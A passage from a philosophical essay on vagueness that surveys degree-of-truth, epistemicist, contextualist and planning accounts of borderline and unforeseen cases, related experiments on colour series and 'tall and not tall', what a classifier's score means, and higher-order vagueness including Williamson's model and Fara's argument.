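It is also unclear why every sharpening should count equally. For "tall", one could weight them by how speakers vary. In Égré's example, the threshold for "tall" varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 185 cm exceeds about 84 per cent of the possible thresholds. Decock and Douven derive verities from how concepts relate to each other in a space of similarities. Both proposals need a scale or space in which the new case already has a place, and the radiating metal has none.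 If one sharpening of "gold" excludes all radiating metals and another admits them, counting the two equally would make the statement 0.5 true, but dividing the first into twenty, one for each kind of radiation that might matter, would give a different number. The minimum rule doesn't solve this problem, because it only combines degrees that have already been assigned.

### How confident to be about shade 5

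Suppose you see shade 5 in good light and know everything the designers stipulated. For an epistemicist, any remaining doubt about whether it is bluege is ordinary uncertainty. If you think the ten possible places for the boundary are equally likely, your credence that shade 5 is bluege should be 0.5. Your credence that shade 3 is bluege and shade 5 is not should be 0.2. Counting gives the same numbers, but here they measure ignorance of a fact.

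Stephen Schiffer argued in *The Things We Mean* (2003) that people's attitudes to borderline cases do not follow the rules of probability. Wright (2006) discusses Schiffer's main example in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*. Each time someone plucks a hair from Tom Cruise's head, the actor gains a gram of fat, until he is borderline bald and borderline fat. Two precise claims about him, which you cannot check, are that he weighs more than 220 pounds (100 kg) and that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs on his scalp. If you are 60 per cent confident of each and treat them as independent, you should be only 36 per cent confident of both. But if you are hesitantly inclined to call him fat, and just as inclined to call him bald, it seems reasonable to be equally inclined to call him both. Epistemicists think you are ignorant of a fact about whether he is fat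 or bald, just as you are about his weight and number of hairs, so the same arithmetic should apply.

The mismatch grows as more claims are joined together. If ten independent claims each have a credence of 0.5, their conjunction has a credence below 0.001. Yet MacFarlane sees nothing irrational in believing that Harry is bald and thin and nice about as firmly as one believes that he is bald.

An epistemicist can reply that the vague claims may not be independent. Someone who suspects that people use such words strictly might expect both "fat" and "bald" to have demanding boundaries, in which case we can't simply multiply the two credences. People also misjudge the probability of conjunctions about plain matters of fact, so their comfort with calling someone "fat and bald" is weak evidence of how confident they should be. These replies weaken the objection, but they don't explain why the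 drop from 0.6 to 0.36 seems obvious for weights and hair counts and out of place for "fat" and "bald".

Schiffer concluded that there are two kinds of partial belief. Ordinary partial belief goes with thinking that something is likely and that better evidence might settle it. Vagueness-related partial belief is feeling pulled toward both accepting and rejecting a claim when there is nothing left to find out. Wright illustrates the difference with soldiers marching past, each shorter than the last. It makes sense to say that each is less likely than the one before to be over 5 feet 10 inches, but odd to say that each is less likely to be tall. Schiffer proposed that the second kind of belief follows the minimum and maximum rules. He also used it to define indeterminacy. Roughly, a claim is indeterminate if someone in ideal conditions could partially believe it in this way.

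Schiffer's proposal has the same problem with Tek and Tim, except that the result is now bad advice about what to believe. It also fails when the two kinds of belief mix. Schiffer requires that your ordinary and vagueness-related degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation, four numbers in all, add up to 1. MacFarlane describes a man who is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and who would regard some of the possibilities as borderline. The man's degrees of belief about "Frank is bald" add up to 1, as do those about "Mary is tall", but when MacFarlane applies Schiffer's rules to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", the four numbers add up to only 0.97.

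Wright's main objection is to Schiffer's definition of indeterminacy in terms of a feeling of being pulled both ways. A neurological disorder might give someone that feeling about whether it will snow tomorrow, but this would not make it indeterminate whether it will snow. Schiffer therefore adds that the concept itself must produce the feeling. Wright argues that vagueness then consists in whatever feature of the concept produces the feeling, and the feeling is only an effect.

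Wright also doubts that the attitude is peculiar to vagueness. Schiffer had invented the word "schmadult", which, like "bluege", has rules that don't cover a middle group. He thought people would firmly believe that someone in that group neither truly is nor truly isn't a schmadult. Wright adds "schmall", which applies to people under 5 feet 6 inches and not to people over 6 feet. Tim is 19 and 5 feet 10 inches tall, so he falls in both gaps. Anyone somewhat inclined to call him a schmadult and somewhat inclined to call him schmall would hardly be less inclined to call him both. If Wright is correct, the same attitude can arise from a gap that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to distinguish borderline cases from unforeseen ones.

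Hartry Field rejects both the epistemicist's credences and Schiffer's rules. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, he complains that epistemicists blur an important distinction in science between facts nobody can verify and questions with no factual answer. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no one could verify whether two distant events are absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. Some details about the inside of a black hole may be facts that nobody will ever discover. Field finds it incredible that there is an undiscoverable fact of this kind about whether Joe is rich, once we know all about his finances.

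His alternative is to have low confidence in both a claim and its negation. He starts from ordinary probabilities and sets your degree of belief in a claim equal to the probability that it is determinately true. If you know it is unsettled whether shade 5 is bluege, you should believe both "shade 5 is bluege" and "shade 5 is not bluege" to degree 0. You should still believe "shade 5 is bluege or it is not" to degree 1, since that is a law of logic. He assigns 0 to both claims to reflect the thought that there is no point in speculating about which is true.

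For the hidden patch that is as likely to be clearly red as borderline, the epistemicist's credences were 0.75 that it is red and 0.25 that it is not. On Field's account, your degree of belief is 0.5 that it is red and 0 that it is not, and the remaining 0.5 is your confidence that it is indeterminate whether the patch is red.

Field himself raises a problem for this attitude: if you are certain that Jones is either bald or not bald, why is it misguided to wonder which? His rule also assigns the same confidence, 0, to shade 1 and shade 9 being bluege once you know that both are unsettled, although almost anyone would call shade 1 bluege more readily. Some philosophers of time believe it is indeterminate today whether a fair coin will land heads tomorrow. If they are right, Field's rule would assign a confidence of 0 to both heads and tails, which would be absurd. One could confine Field's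 attitude to vagueness, and Williams says in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) that different sorts of indeterminacy may call for different attitudes.

Nicholas Smith tries to use a single kind of belief for both vagueness and uncertainty about the facts. On his account, your degree of belief in a claim is its expected degree of truth. Suppose Don is equally likely to have either of two heights, and men of those heights are tall to degrees 0.4 and 0.8. Your degree of belief that he is tall should be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The formula gives ordinary probabilities when there is no vagueness, and the degree of truth when there is no uncertainty about the facts.

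Keefe objects that the formula leaves no room for differences of judgement. If Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, it gives them the same degree of belief that he is tall, although Bob may apply the word more readily. Smith could reply that the formula describes how confident people ought to be, and that at most one of them gets it right. Keefe considers this reply but doubts that the resulting figure would be a useful guide. Smith says that one should not bet on a claim that is unsettled because of vagueness, but that the same number should govern a bet when it arises from ignorance. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* describes two rational people who have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief but decide differently. If that is right, the single number leaves out information that matters for choice.

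Keefe herself concludes that we should not expect a theory of vagueness to supply an exact degree of belief for borderline cases. People shown a borderline red patch say they don't know, call it reddish, or decline to answer, and she sees no reason to think that one exact degree of belief lies behind all these responses. Her conclusion fits the unforeseen cases best. Someone who first hears about the radiating metal may have no inclination either way, and assigning her a degree of belief of 0.5 would make her attitude look like the one she has toward a coin toss.

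### Tall and not tall

Sentences such as "he is tall and not tall" offer a partial test of these theories. By the minimum rule, this sentence is half true of a man who is tall to degree 0.5 and less true of anyone taller or shorter. If we count sharpenings, it is false of everyone, as supervaluationists and epistemicists also hold.

Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), showed 76 people a picture of five men in a police line-up, ranging in height from 5 feet 4 inches (163 cm) to 6 feet 6 inches (198 cm). For each man, participants marked "tall", "not tall", "tall and not tall" and "neither tall nor not tall" true or false, or answered that they could not tell. For the man who was 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm), about 45 per cent marked "tall and not tall" true and about 41 per cent marked it false. About 54 per cent marked "neither tall nor not tall" true. Far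 fewer people accepted either description for the shortest and tallest men.

David Ripley found a similar pattern in *Contradictions at the Borders* (2011). He showed 149 students seven pairs of a circle and a square, each pair a different distance apart. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the claim that the circle "is near the square and isn't near the square", or with one of three variants. Average agreement was highest for a pair in the middle of the range of distances, at 4.1, just above the midpoint of the scale.

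The minimum rule predicts the peak in the middle, but Alxatib and Pelletier's other figures count against it. Only 25 per cent of participants marked "not tall" as true of the man of 180 cm, so at least about a fifth of participants accepted "tall and not tall" without accepting "not tall". Under the rule, an "and" sentence can never be truer than either half.

Supervaluationists and epistemicists have to say that these participants were mistaken or that they heard the sentence in a special way. Perhaps they took it to mean that the man was tall by one standard and not by another. Ripley's variants make this less likely. One of them, "the circle both is and isn't near the square", uses "near" only once, which leaves less room for a shift in meaning, yet participants agreed with it about as much as with the others. Participants may instead have used the sentence to say that the man was borderline,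 neither clearly tall nor clearly not, which every theory can accept as true. The experiments therefore refute the idea that ordinary speakers find such sentences absurd, but they do not show that any contradiction is even half true. Both also used familiar scales, height and distance, so we cannot infer from them how people would describe an unforeseen case.

### What a classifier's score means

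A program that sorts pictures also produces numbers between 0 and 1, and people often read them as confidence. In Égré's description, engineers train such a program on pictures that people have labelled. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the program's settings to reduce a measure of error, which is typically high when the program gives a low probability to the label a person chose.

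Suppose the training set contains many pictures of shade 4, and people labelled 60 per cent of them "bluege" and the rest "not bluege". If the program gives shade 4 a score of s for "bluege", the usual cost per picture averages

−0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s),

which is lowest when s = 0.6. A well-trained program will therefore give shade 4 a score close to 0.6. The score estimates how often labellers apply the word to pictures like this one.

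A degree theorist may take this as a fair measure of how true "shade 4 is bluege" is, and an epistemicist may take it as evidence about where the hidden boundary lies. The training is the same on either interpretation, and would also be the same if the pictures were blurred photographs of clear cases, 60 per cent of them bluege. The painter with the closed pot and the observer of shade 4 would then get the same number from the program, although the painter could settle the question by opening the pot. If a single person had labelled every picture and always drawn the line just after shade 3, shade 4 would score close to 0. The program would have learned only one sharpening, and the score would not show that shade 4 was borderline.

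Scores for novel inputs are harder still to interpret. Égré's suggestion that a low top score indicates open texture works only if there are many classes. With just "vehicle" and "not a vehicle", the two scores must add up to 1, so the higher one cannot fall below 0.5, and the program cannot represent Field's low confidence in both. A network may also give a high score to something very different from its training pictures, because nothing in the training penalised it for doing so. Other evidence is needed to tell whether a score of 0.6 reflects a blurred picture, disagreement among speakers or a thing that nobody had considered. Such evidence could include a clearer picture, several people's labels for the same item, or a measure of how far the input lies from anything in the training set.

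## Contextualism: speakers may settle a borderline case either way

Contextualists think the meaning of a vague word leaves competent speakers free to decide some cases as they go along. If 60 per cent of the people who label pictures of shade 4 call it bluege and the rest call it not bluege, contextualists think both groups may have used the word correctly, while an epistemicist has to say that one group is wrong. *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* gives the example of a series of bottles. If bottle 50 is borderline expensive, a competent speaker may call it expensive, deny that it is, or decline to answer.

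Philosophers generally agree that vague words depend partly on context. A man can be tall for an accountant and short for a basketball player. Shapiro argues in *Vagueness in Context* (2006) that what a vague word applies to also changes within a single conversation, and that in some cases a competent speaker can either apply the word or deny that it applies without misusing it or getting the facts wrong.

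### Verdicts that stretch a word

Soames holds that speakers can settle some of the cases that the rules for "bluege" leave open. When someone calls shade 5 bluege and her hearers accept this, the word then applies, for that conversation, to shade 5, every bluer shade, and any shade that people cannot tell apart from shade 5 by eye.

The new boundary is sharp, and people can find it. Suppose we add two very fine steps after shade 5. Nobody can tell shade 5 from the first step, or the first step from the second, but the second looks less blue than shade 5 when the two are side by side. The first step is now bluege, and the second is still unsettled. Someone who compares the second step only with the first will see no difference and may call it bluege too. If her hearers also accept that, the boundary moves again.

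Shapiro studies the forced march, a sorites argument run as a series of questions that speakers must answer one by one. They begin by calling the shades bluege, and since they will not keep doing so all the way to beige, they must switch somewhere. Shapiro treats their answers as entries in a conversational record, an idea he adapts from David Lewis, who compared a conversation to a game with a running score. Suppose the speakers agree that shades 1 to 5 are bluege and then say that shade 6 is not. The verdict on shade 6 goes on the record and the verdict on shade 5 comes off, perhaps along with the verdict on shade 4, because a competent speaker cannot judge two nearly identical shades differently at the same time. The record therefore never contains a bluege shade next to one that is not. If the questioner turns back, the speakers will call shade 5 not bluege, and perhaps shade 4, before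 they switch again.

Diana Raffman explains the switch psychologically. *Against metaphysics by fiat* (Zeller 2025) reports that she compares it to a Gestalt switch, the sudden change in how someone sees an ambiguous drawing. Speakers have no access to what triggers it. The switching point can differ between people and between occasions, and *Forced-march Sorites arguments and linguistic competence* (Åkerman 2013) describes a view on which a vague word's extension is therefore relative to a speaker and a time. This view ties the word closely to its use, but it implies that two people who switch at different shades don't contradict each other about the shades in between.

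Jason Stanley raised a difficulty for all views on which a vague word's extension shifts as speakers use it. Someone walking along a row of patches can say, "This one is red, and this one is too, and this one is too." If "red" stood for a slightly different property each time, "too" would be out of place. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane uses this point against Soames, Raffman and Shapiro. He agrees with them that speakers may settle a borderline case either way, but thinks they explain this badly.

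### Eleven apples and a hidden threshold

MacFarlane imagines eleven apples on a table, with diameters of 92, 85, 84, 83, 80, 75, 70, 68, 62, 57 and 52 mm. If a speaker asks for "the large apple", you will hand her the 92 mm one. She could equally have asked for "a few of the large apples", which presupposes that there are several. If she asks for the four large ones, she will get those from 92 to 83 mm. All these requests are acceptable, although she is comparing the same eleven apples each time. Hearers can object that there is more than one large apple, but they usually assume that she has her reasons and go along with the request.

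In his earlier-mentioned paper against epistemicism, MacFarlane turns this flexibility into an argument:

1. A speaker who asserts something intends her hearers to recognise what she is asserting.
2. Even when everyone knows which things she is comparing, she may draw the line for "large" in different places on different occasions.
3. So if a threshold is part of what she asserts, it is a threshold for that occasion, and her hearers need some way to identify it.
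4. Speakers rarely have an exact threshold in mind, and nothing else identifies one for their hearers.
5. So a threshold that nobody can know is not part of what she asserts.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Suppose you gasp at some news to make your boss think you had not already heard it. You do not *mean* by the gasp that the news is new to you, because you are not trying to get your boss to recognise your intention.

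An epistemicist can accept that premise. People can understand the claim that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building without knowing either building's height, because "the height of the Empire State Building" is enough to identify that height. Perhaps "the threshold for 'tall'" works in the same way. MacFarlane grants that it would if "tall" always had the same threshold for a given set of things being compared, so he needs the second premise.

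The epistemicist could reject the second premise and insist that it is false that the 83 mm apple is large, even if saying so is useful. MacFarlane answers that nothing in the conventional meaning of "large" favours one of the requests over the others. That seems right about the apples, but Williamson already holds that use fixes boundaries in ways nobody can trace, so he can accept that nobody can see what favours one request.

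Another reply is that hearers can identify the threshold as the one the speaker intends. But she may not intend any. She may have decided to count American men over 195 cm as tall and those under 185 cm as not tall, and have decided nothing about a man of 192 cm. The epistemicist could say that hearers identify the threshold as "the threshold in force in this context", but MacFarlane thinks this description is not enough for understanding. If I say "That's a nice one" and give you no clue which thing I mean, you have not understood me, even though you can describe it as the thing I was referring to.

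The comparison is not exact, because you learn almost nothing from "That's a nice one" but a good deal about George's height from "George is tall." An epistemicist can say that communication needs no more than this. MacFarlane would reply that the exact threshold then contributes nothing to our understanding of each other, so a theory of meaning should leave it out. But epistemicists believe in thresholds mainly because of bivalence and classical logic, so they can agree that thresholds do not help explain communication and still maintain that they exist.

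Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, gives a reason to doubt the first premise. Getting ready for a party, Chet tells his friend Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." He could mean that every beer they bought is in the bucket in the backyard, or that every beer for the guests is in the bucket filled with ice. Chet need not have had one of these in mind, and Tim understands him well enough without choosing between them. If hearers often do not have to identify a single content, their inability to identify a threshold is weaker evidence that there is none. This does not establish the threshold that epistemicists posit, however, because Buchanan thinks that in such cases nothing makes one of the candidates what the speaker asserted.

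If the argument works, it also counts against theories that replace a hidden threshold with a hidden gap or hidden degrees of truth. People who cannot coordinate on one boundary are unlikely to coordinate on the two boundaries of a gap, or on an exact degree of truth for every diameter.

### Calling an apple large as a plan

MacFarlane illustrates his alternative with an apple-sorting plant, where large apples go to the supermarket and the rest become juice. The conveyor belt is marked with a grid of one-millimetre squares, so a new worker can see each apple's size. When the supervisor points to an 84 mm apple and says "This is a large one", the worker learns nothing about its size. According to MacFarlane, the supervisor is proposing a joint plan to count apples at least that size as large, and the worker accepts the plan by going along with it. He borrows this approach from Allan Gibbard,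 who holds that "I ought to pack now" expresses a plan to pack rather than describing a special kind of fact.

Some remarks combine plans and facts. Suppose the speakers have called the 84 mm apple large and the 75 mm apple not large. In whole millimetres, the cut-off (the smallest size to count as large) is then somewhere from 76 to 84. Another apple could measure 83, 84 or 85 mm, so there are 3 × 9 = 27 combinations of size and cut-off. If someone says "This apple is large too" and the others accept it, they rule out only the combination of an 83 mm apple and an 84 mm cut-off. All three sizes and all nine cut-offs remain open. MacFarlane concludes that we cannot split such a remark into information about the apple and a separate decision about the word.

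On this view, speakers have not chosen a cut-off, and there is no fact about where it lies for them to be uncertain about. MacFarlane finds support in how people talk. Once we know that an apple measures 80 mm, it is natural to say "I can't decide whether to count it as large" and odd to say "It's probably large." If we are comparing it with a baseball whose size we can only estimate, "It's probably as large as the baseball" is natural and "I can't decide whether to count it as large as the baseball" is odd. This contrast is not decisive, because a new worker could easily say that an 80 mm apple is probably large, although she might be guessing at how her colleagues use the word.

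Vagueness as indecision is compatible with classical logic. The 80 mm apple will be large or not large whatever cut-off the speakers choose, so MacFarlane can accept the law of excluded middle. He can even accept that "it is large" is true or false, provided that "true" depends on the plan in the same way as "large" does.

MacFarlane also allows a boundary that Shapiro's speakers could not draw. The supervisor may call the 84 mm apple large and the 83 mm apple medium, which may be sensible in a plant where every apple has to go into a crate. He thinks we usually resist such boundaries for practical reasons. An admissions office that has identified some clear acceptances and rejections would be unwise to set an exact cutoff score before reading the other files, because the applicants may turn out to be unusually good, or many may have similar scores. In a forced march, someone who has accepted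 one apple as large has no purpose for which the next millimetre matters, so she has no good reason to deny that the next apple is large.

Buchanan objects that plans are as hard for hearers to recover as thresholds. Someone who says "I should smoke" may plan to have a cigarette soon, without having decided where or when. Her plan rules out many things, such as smoking notebook paper in a pipe, but no hearer could work out exactly what it allows. If understanding her requires identifying the exact content of her plan, hardly anyone will understand her. This is a serious problem for MacFarlane's hope of explaining all underspecified speech in terms of plans, but less serious for the 84 mm apple, where the supervisor's proposal is easy to state. MacFarlane has not given up that hope. Umeå University's (2025) announcement of his lectures there describes how he applies the idea to "I went to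 a local bar", said by someone with no definite idea of how local.

### Colour series in the laboratory

If speakers are free to go either way, we might expect the same person to classify the same shade differently on different occasions, even in the same light. Psychologists and philosophers have tested this by showing people series of colours in a fixed order. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), by Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley, reports two studies with coloured squares on the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. Participants chose between two colour names in one task and answered yes or no about a single name in another. The researchers were looking for hysteresis, a tendency to stay with the first category for longer, but found that people tended to leave it early, an effect they call enhanced contrast.

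Zeller illustrates the effect with an imaginary series of thirty patches that runs from clear orange (patch 1) to clear yellow (patch 30). If people start at the orange end, they might call patch 15 yellow, but if they start at the yellow end, they might already say that patch 21 is not yellow. People would therefore give opposite verdicts on patches 15 to 21 depending on where they started.

Raffman also found enhanced contrast, but she then reversed the series just after people had switched categories. Zeller reports that most of her participants kept the new category for more than one patch. Someone who had called patch 14 orange and patch 15 yellow would typically call patch 14 yellow on the way back. So hysteresis appeared, but only after people had switched and the series had reversed.

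James Hampton and colleagues found which colour patch each participant placed between two colours, then paired it with other patches. According to Zeller, people tended to put the middle patch in the same category as a very similar neighbour, but the more clearly yellow the neighbour was, the less likely they were to call the middle patch yellow. The same happened with pictures that blended a dog's face with a cat's.

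Raffman's reversals fit Shapiro's account well, since people remove the verdict on patch 14 from the conversational record when they switch at patch 15. They fit MacFarlane's less well, since he describes a march along a series as gradually firming up a plan. Someone who calls patch 14 orange and then yellow has abandoned part of her plan. MacFarlane could answer that people readily abandon a plan when nothing depends on it.

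But the experiments do not establish that both verdicts are correct. An epistemicist can say that the order of the patches biases people, so at least one of their answers is wrong. The same sort of bias could affect estimates of length, where we could check the answers with a ruler. Zeller finds it implausible that so many competent speakers are being irrational. Zeller thinks a middle patch resembles clear cases of both colours, and the order makes one resemblance or the other more noticeable. This explains why the verdicts vary, but there could still be a hidden right answer.

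### Tossing a coin over Herbert

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that a speaker may settle a borderline case without anyone else's agreement. Herbert is borderline bald, and Chang thinks it is indeterminate whether he is bald. In a passage that Zeller quotes, she says that "resolution of this indeterminacy can be appropriately given by a coin flip." She thinks the toss can settle whether Herbert is bald, not just which group to put him in when someone has to choose. She thinks a coin toss cannot settle a hard choice in this way, such as which of two careers is better, and she concludes that hard choices are not borderline cases.

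Zeller takes Chang to mean that the toss provides a conclusive reason for one answer. The reason must concern Herbert's relation to the word "bald", so a million-dollar reward for calling him bald would not count. Zeller argues that Herbert's likeness to clearly bald men is a reason to call him bald, that his likeness to men who are clearly not bald is a reason not to, and that an arbitrary decision is too weak to defeat either reason. Suppose Harry resembles both groups as evenly as Herbert does. If someone stipulates that Herbert is bald without mentioning Harry, the two men still seem to be on a par.

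Zeller contrasts Herbert with a ball that lands exactly on the goal line in a game whose rules do not cover that case. Nothing about the ball favours either answer, so perhaps a free decision can settle whether it is a goal. Someone in charge of the rules can certainly settle it by declaring that such balls count.

Zeller thinks contextualism does not rescue Chang. Raffman's switches are involuntary, and Shapiro requires the other speakers to agree, so a stipulation could at most help to change the context. Zeller sets MacFarlane's theory aside, but argues that planning to treat Herbert as bald would answer only the practical question of what to do with him. MacFarlane can reply that no further question remains once everybody has decided how to count Herbert.

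Moral cases suggest that speakers who settle a borderline case differently sometimes still disagree. Zeller points out that if one person stipulates that an abortion at 150 days is permissible and another stipulates that it is not, they surely still disagree. Chang could say that this shows the case is not borderline, but anyone who accepts Schoenfield's examples of moral vagueness will find that hard to believe.

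### Who may settle an unforeseen case

The ball on the line is a poor model for most unforeseen cases. With Waismann's radiating metal, or a child whose genetic mother and birth mother are different women, people have reasons on both sides, as they do with Herbert. Deciding by coin toss would mean ignoring those reasons.

Contextualists leave borderline cases to speakers who can reply to one another. On Soames's account, a speaker can extend a word to a borderline case only if hearers accept it, and on Shapiro's, a verdict counts only if the speakers agree on it. For MacFarlane, a verdict is a proposal that others may reject. If a park keeper tells someone that her hoverboard is a vehicle, she can object that it is more like a pair of roller skates. Other visitors may agree with her, and the keeper may back down.

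Suppose an automatic camera system classifies hoverboards as vehicles and fines the riders, and nobody reviews its verdicts. The riders have to pay, but on these three accounts the system has not settled that a hoverboard is a vehicle, because nobody has accepted its classification. Raffman's account requires only a competent speaker's response, but applying it here would require showing that the system is a competent speaker and not just a device that reproduces patterns in other people's verdicts.

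People can give a machine's verdicts more standing. Whoever is in charge of the park's rules could announce that the system's classifications will count, much as the person in charge of the ball game could make a ruling. The classifications would then rest on her authority, though it is doubtful how far that authority extends to a case she never considered. Riders could also accept a classification by letting it stand when they know about it and could contest it. Their silence is not acceptance if they have not heard of it or have nobody to complain to. Sending the first hoverboard case to a reviewer who can overturn the classification would at least give one person the chance to reject it.

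## Higher-order vagueness: where the borderline cases begin

Before sending borderline cases to a reviewer, someone has to decide which cases are borderline, and that can be as hard as deciding the cases themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, the borderline between day and night. We are as unsure when twilight begins as when day has ended. So "borderline case" seems to have borderline cases of its own, and these may have borderline cases in turn. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

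An invented word can lack higher-order vagueness. Anyone who knows the stipulations for "bluege" can say that the unsettled cases are exactly shades 1 to 9. Wright (2010) gives a similar example in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*. Suppose we stipulate that something is a pearl if it has a certain chemical constitution and appearance and formed naturally inside an oyster, and that it is not a pearl if it lacks that constitution and appearance. This leaves artificial pearls unsettled. If we line up pearls, then artificial pearls, then plastic ones, the breaks between the groups are abrupt. A row of patches from red to orange has no such breaks, and many philosophers conclude that the borderline region of "red" has blurred edges.

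### Definitely definitely blue

A shade is a borderline case of "blue" if it is neither definitely blue nor definitely not blue. Likewise, a shade is a borderline case of "definitely blue" if it is neither definitely definitely blue nor definitely not definitely blue. We can add "definitely" as many times as we like.

*Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* (Mahtani 2008) explains a model of higher-order vagueness that Williamson proposed in 1999. The model contains a set of points, each of which is a completely sharp interpretation of the language. The points agree about precise facts, such as the wavelength of the light a patch reflects, but differ over which patches count as blue. "Definitely p" is true at a point when p is true at every point close to it.

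Take a row of 100 shades from blue to green, numbered from the blue end. At point 50, shade 50 is the last blue shade; at point 51, shade 51 is; and so on. Suppose that two points are close if their numbers differ by at most five. At point 50, we then get:

| Description | Shades it applies to |
|---|---|
| Blue | 1 to 50 |
| Definitely blue | 1 to 45 |
| Definitely definitely blue | 1 to 40 |
| Definitely not blue | 56 to 100 |

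Shade 43 is definitely blue at point 50. But at point 47, which is close to point 50, only shades up to 42 are definitely blue, so at point 50 shade 43 is not definitely definitely blue. Each further "definitely" removes another five shades. This happens because closeness is not transitive. Point 45 is close to point 50, and point 40 is close to point 45, but point 40 is not close to point 50. If closeness were transitive, every definitely blue shade would also be definitely definitely blue.

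Epistemicists think that one of the points is correct and that the points close to it are interpretations that could easily have been correct without anyone noticing. "Definitely p" then means roughly that p has the margin for error that knowledge requires. If point 50 is correct, shade 43 is definitely blue, but nobody can know that it is definitely blue. Supervaluationists deny that any point is correct. They treat the points as sharpenings, and the points close to a sharpening are the ones admissible from its standpoint. On their reading, it is unsettled whether shade 43 is definitely blue, because it is definitely blue at point 50 but not at point 47. "Admissible" is therefore vague too, and so is "supertrue".

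The model may not suit epistemicists. It guarantees Distribution, the principle that if p and "if p, then q" are both definite, then q is definite. Magidor argues in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness* that followers of Williamson should reject this principle. Let n be the exact height in metres above which people are tall. We can know just by thinking that if "tall" refers to being over n metres in height, then someone is tall just in case they are over n metres, so this conditional is definite. Magidor thinks its antecedent is also definite, even though nobody knows it, but its consequent is not. For Williamson, a sentence can be borderline only if it uses a word whose meaning could easily have been slightly different, and the antecedent mentions "tall" without using it. Williamson replies that the antecedent does use such a word, "refers".

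Williamson also used the model to ask whether vagueness could stop at some level. Suppose closeness is symmetric, so that if x is close to y, y is close to x. He proved that "definitely p" is then equivalent to "definitely not definitely not definitely p". A sentence with no vagueness at the third order would therefore have none at the second. Every sentence would be precise at the first order, precise at the second, or vague at every order.

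Mahtani rejects the assumption of symmetry. "Definitely" is itself vague, so its interpretation can be more or less strict at different points, and a point where it is stricter has more points close to it. She compares this to two people who live five miles apart. One counts anyone within ten miles as living near her, while the other counts only people within one mile, so only the first would say that the other lives near her. Without symmetry, Williamson's proof fails, and a sentence could be vague at the third order and precise at the fourth. Mahtani argues only that Williamson's view leaves room for such a sentence, not that one exists.

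### Hidden lines in the rival theories

Many people reject epistemicism because they cannot believe in a last blue shade that nobody can find, but rival theories seem to imply hidden boundaries too. If some statements are neither true nor false, there is a last shade that we can truly call blue. If truth comes in degrees, there is a last shade that is blue to degree 1. MacFarlane, who avoids hidden boundaries by treating verdicts as plans, thinks these theories have no clear motivation, because their supporters must explain why nobody can find the boundaries, and with that explanation they might as well accept bivalence.

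A supervaluationist can answer that "definitely blue" is vague too, so no particular shade is the last definitely blue one. Rayo (2005), in *Vague Representation*, points out that this only postpones the problem. We can call a shade absolutely blue if it is definitely blue, definitely definitely blue, and so on without end. If a finite row contains any absolutely blue shades, one of them seems to be the last.

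One could deny that anything is absolutely blue, since ten "definitely"s exclude even the bluest of the 100 shades in the row. But this is hard to accept for other words, such as "bald". Wright imagines a man called Kojak whose scalp looks hairless under any microscope. It seems absurd that "Kojak is bald" should stop being definite at the tenth level or the thousandth. To protect the clearest cases in the row, we could leave out silly interpretations and keep only points 20 to 80. Shades 1 to 20 are then blue at every point, so they are absolutely blue. Shade 21 is not absolutely blue, because a chain of close points leads from point 50 to point 20, where shade 21 is not blue. This puts a sharp line after shade 20.

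Epistemicism's rivals may still have an advantage, because their hidden lines matter less to speakers. Soames (2003), in *Higher-Order Vagueness for Partially Defined Predicates*, argues that speakers care a lot about the difference between truth and falsity, so it would be strange if people who fully understood a word could not tell roughly where it stopped being true of things. However, nobody needs to know exactly where the rules of the language stop requiring a verdict and start merely permitting it. Soames admits that it remains a puzzle how ordinary use could fix either kind of line so exactly.

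### Fara's argument

Delia Graff Fara showed that truth-value gaps cannot explain why every transition in a sorites series seems gradual. The explanation would rely on what she calls gap principles. The simplest is that a definitely blue shade never comes immediately before a definitely not blue one. But the change from definitely blue to not definitely blue seems just as gradual, so we need a similar principle for "definitely blue", another for "definitely definitely blue", and so on.

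Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, sets out her proof. It also uses the rule that from p we may infer "definitely p", which holds if "definitely" means "it is true that" and validity means preserving supertruth. Take four shades in a row, A to D, where A is blue and D is not:

1. D is not blue, so D is definitely not blue. (By the rule.)
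2. So C is not definitely blue. (Otherwise a definitely blue shade would come immediately before a definitely not blue one.)
3. So C is definitely not definitely blue. (By the rule.)
4. So B is not definitely definitely blue. (By the gap principle for "definitely blue".)
5. So B is definitely not definitely definitely blue. (By the rule.)
6. So A is not definitely definitely definitely blue. (By the gap principle for "definitely definitely blue".)
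7. But A is blue, so three uses of the rule make A definitely definitely definitely blue, which contradicts line 6.

A row of four shades would be very abrupt, but the same proof works for a longer row with more steps. A row of a million shades leads to a contradiction after 999,999 gap principles. Fara compares the proof to holding the first member of the series in your left hand and the last in your right. To show that each transition is gradual, you have to keep moving your right hand one place to the left until you run out of things to hold.

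The proof is not a problem for epistemicists, because they reject the rule. On their view, a shade can be blue without being definitely blue. *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (Fara, 2003) notes that "definitely" could also mean "it is known that" or "it would not be misleading to assert that", and the rule is not plausible on either reading.

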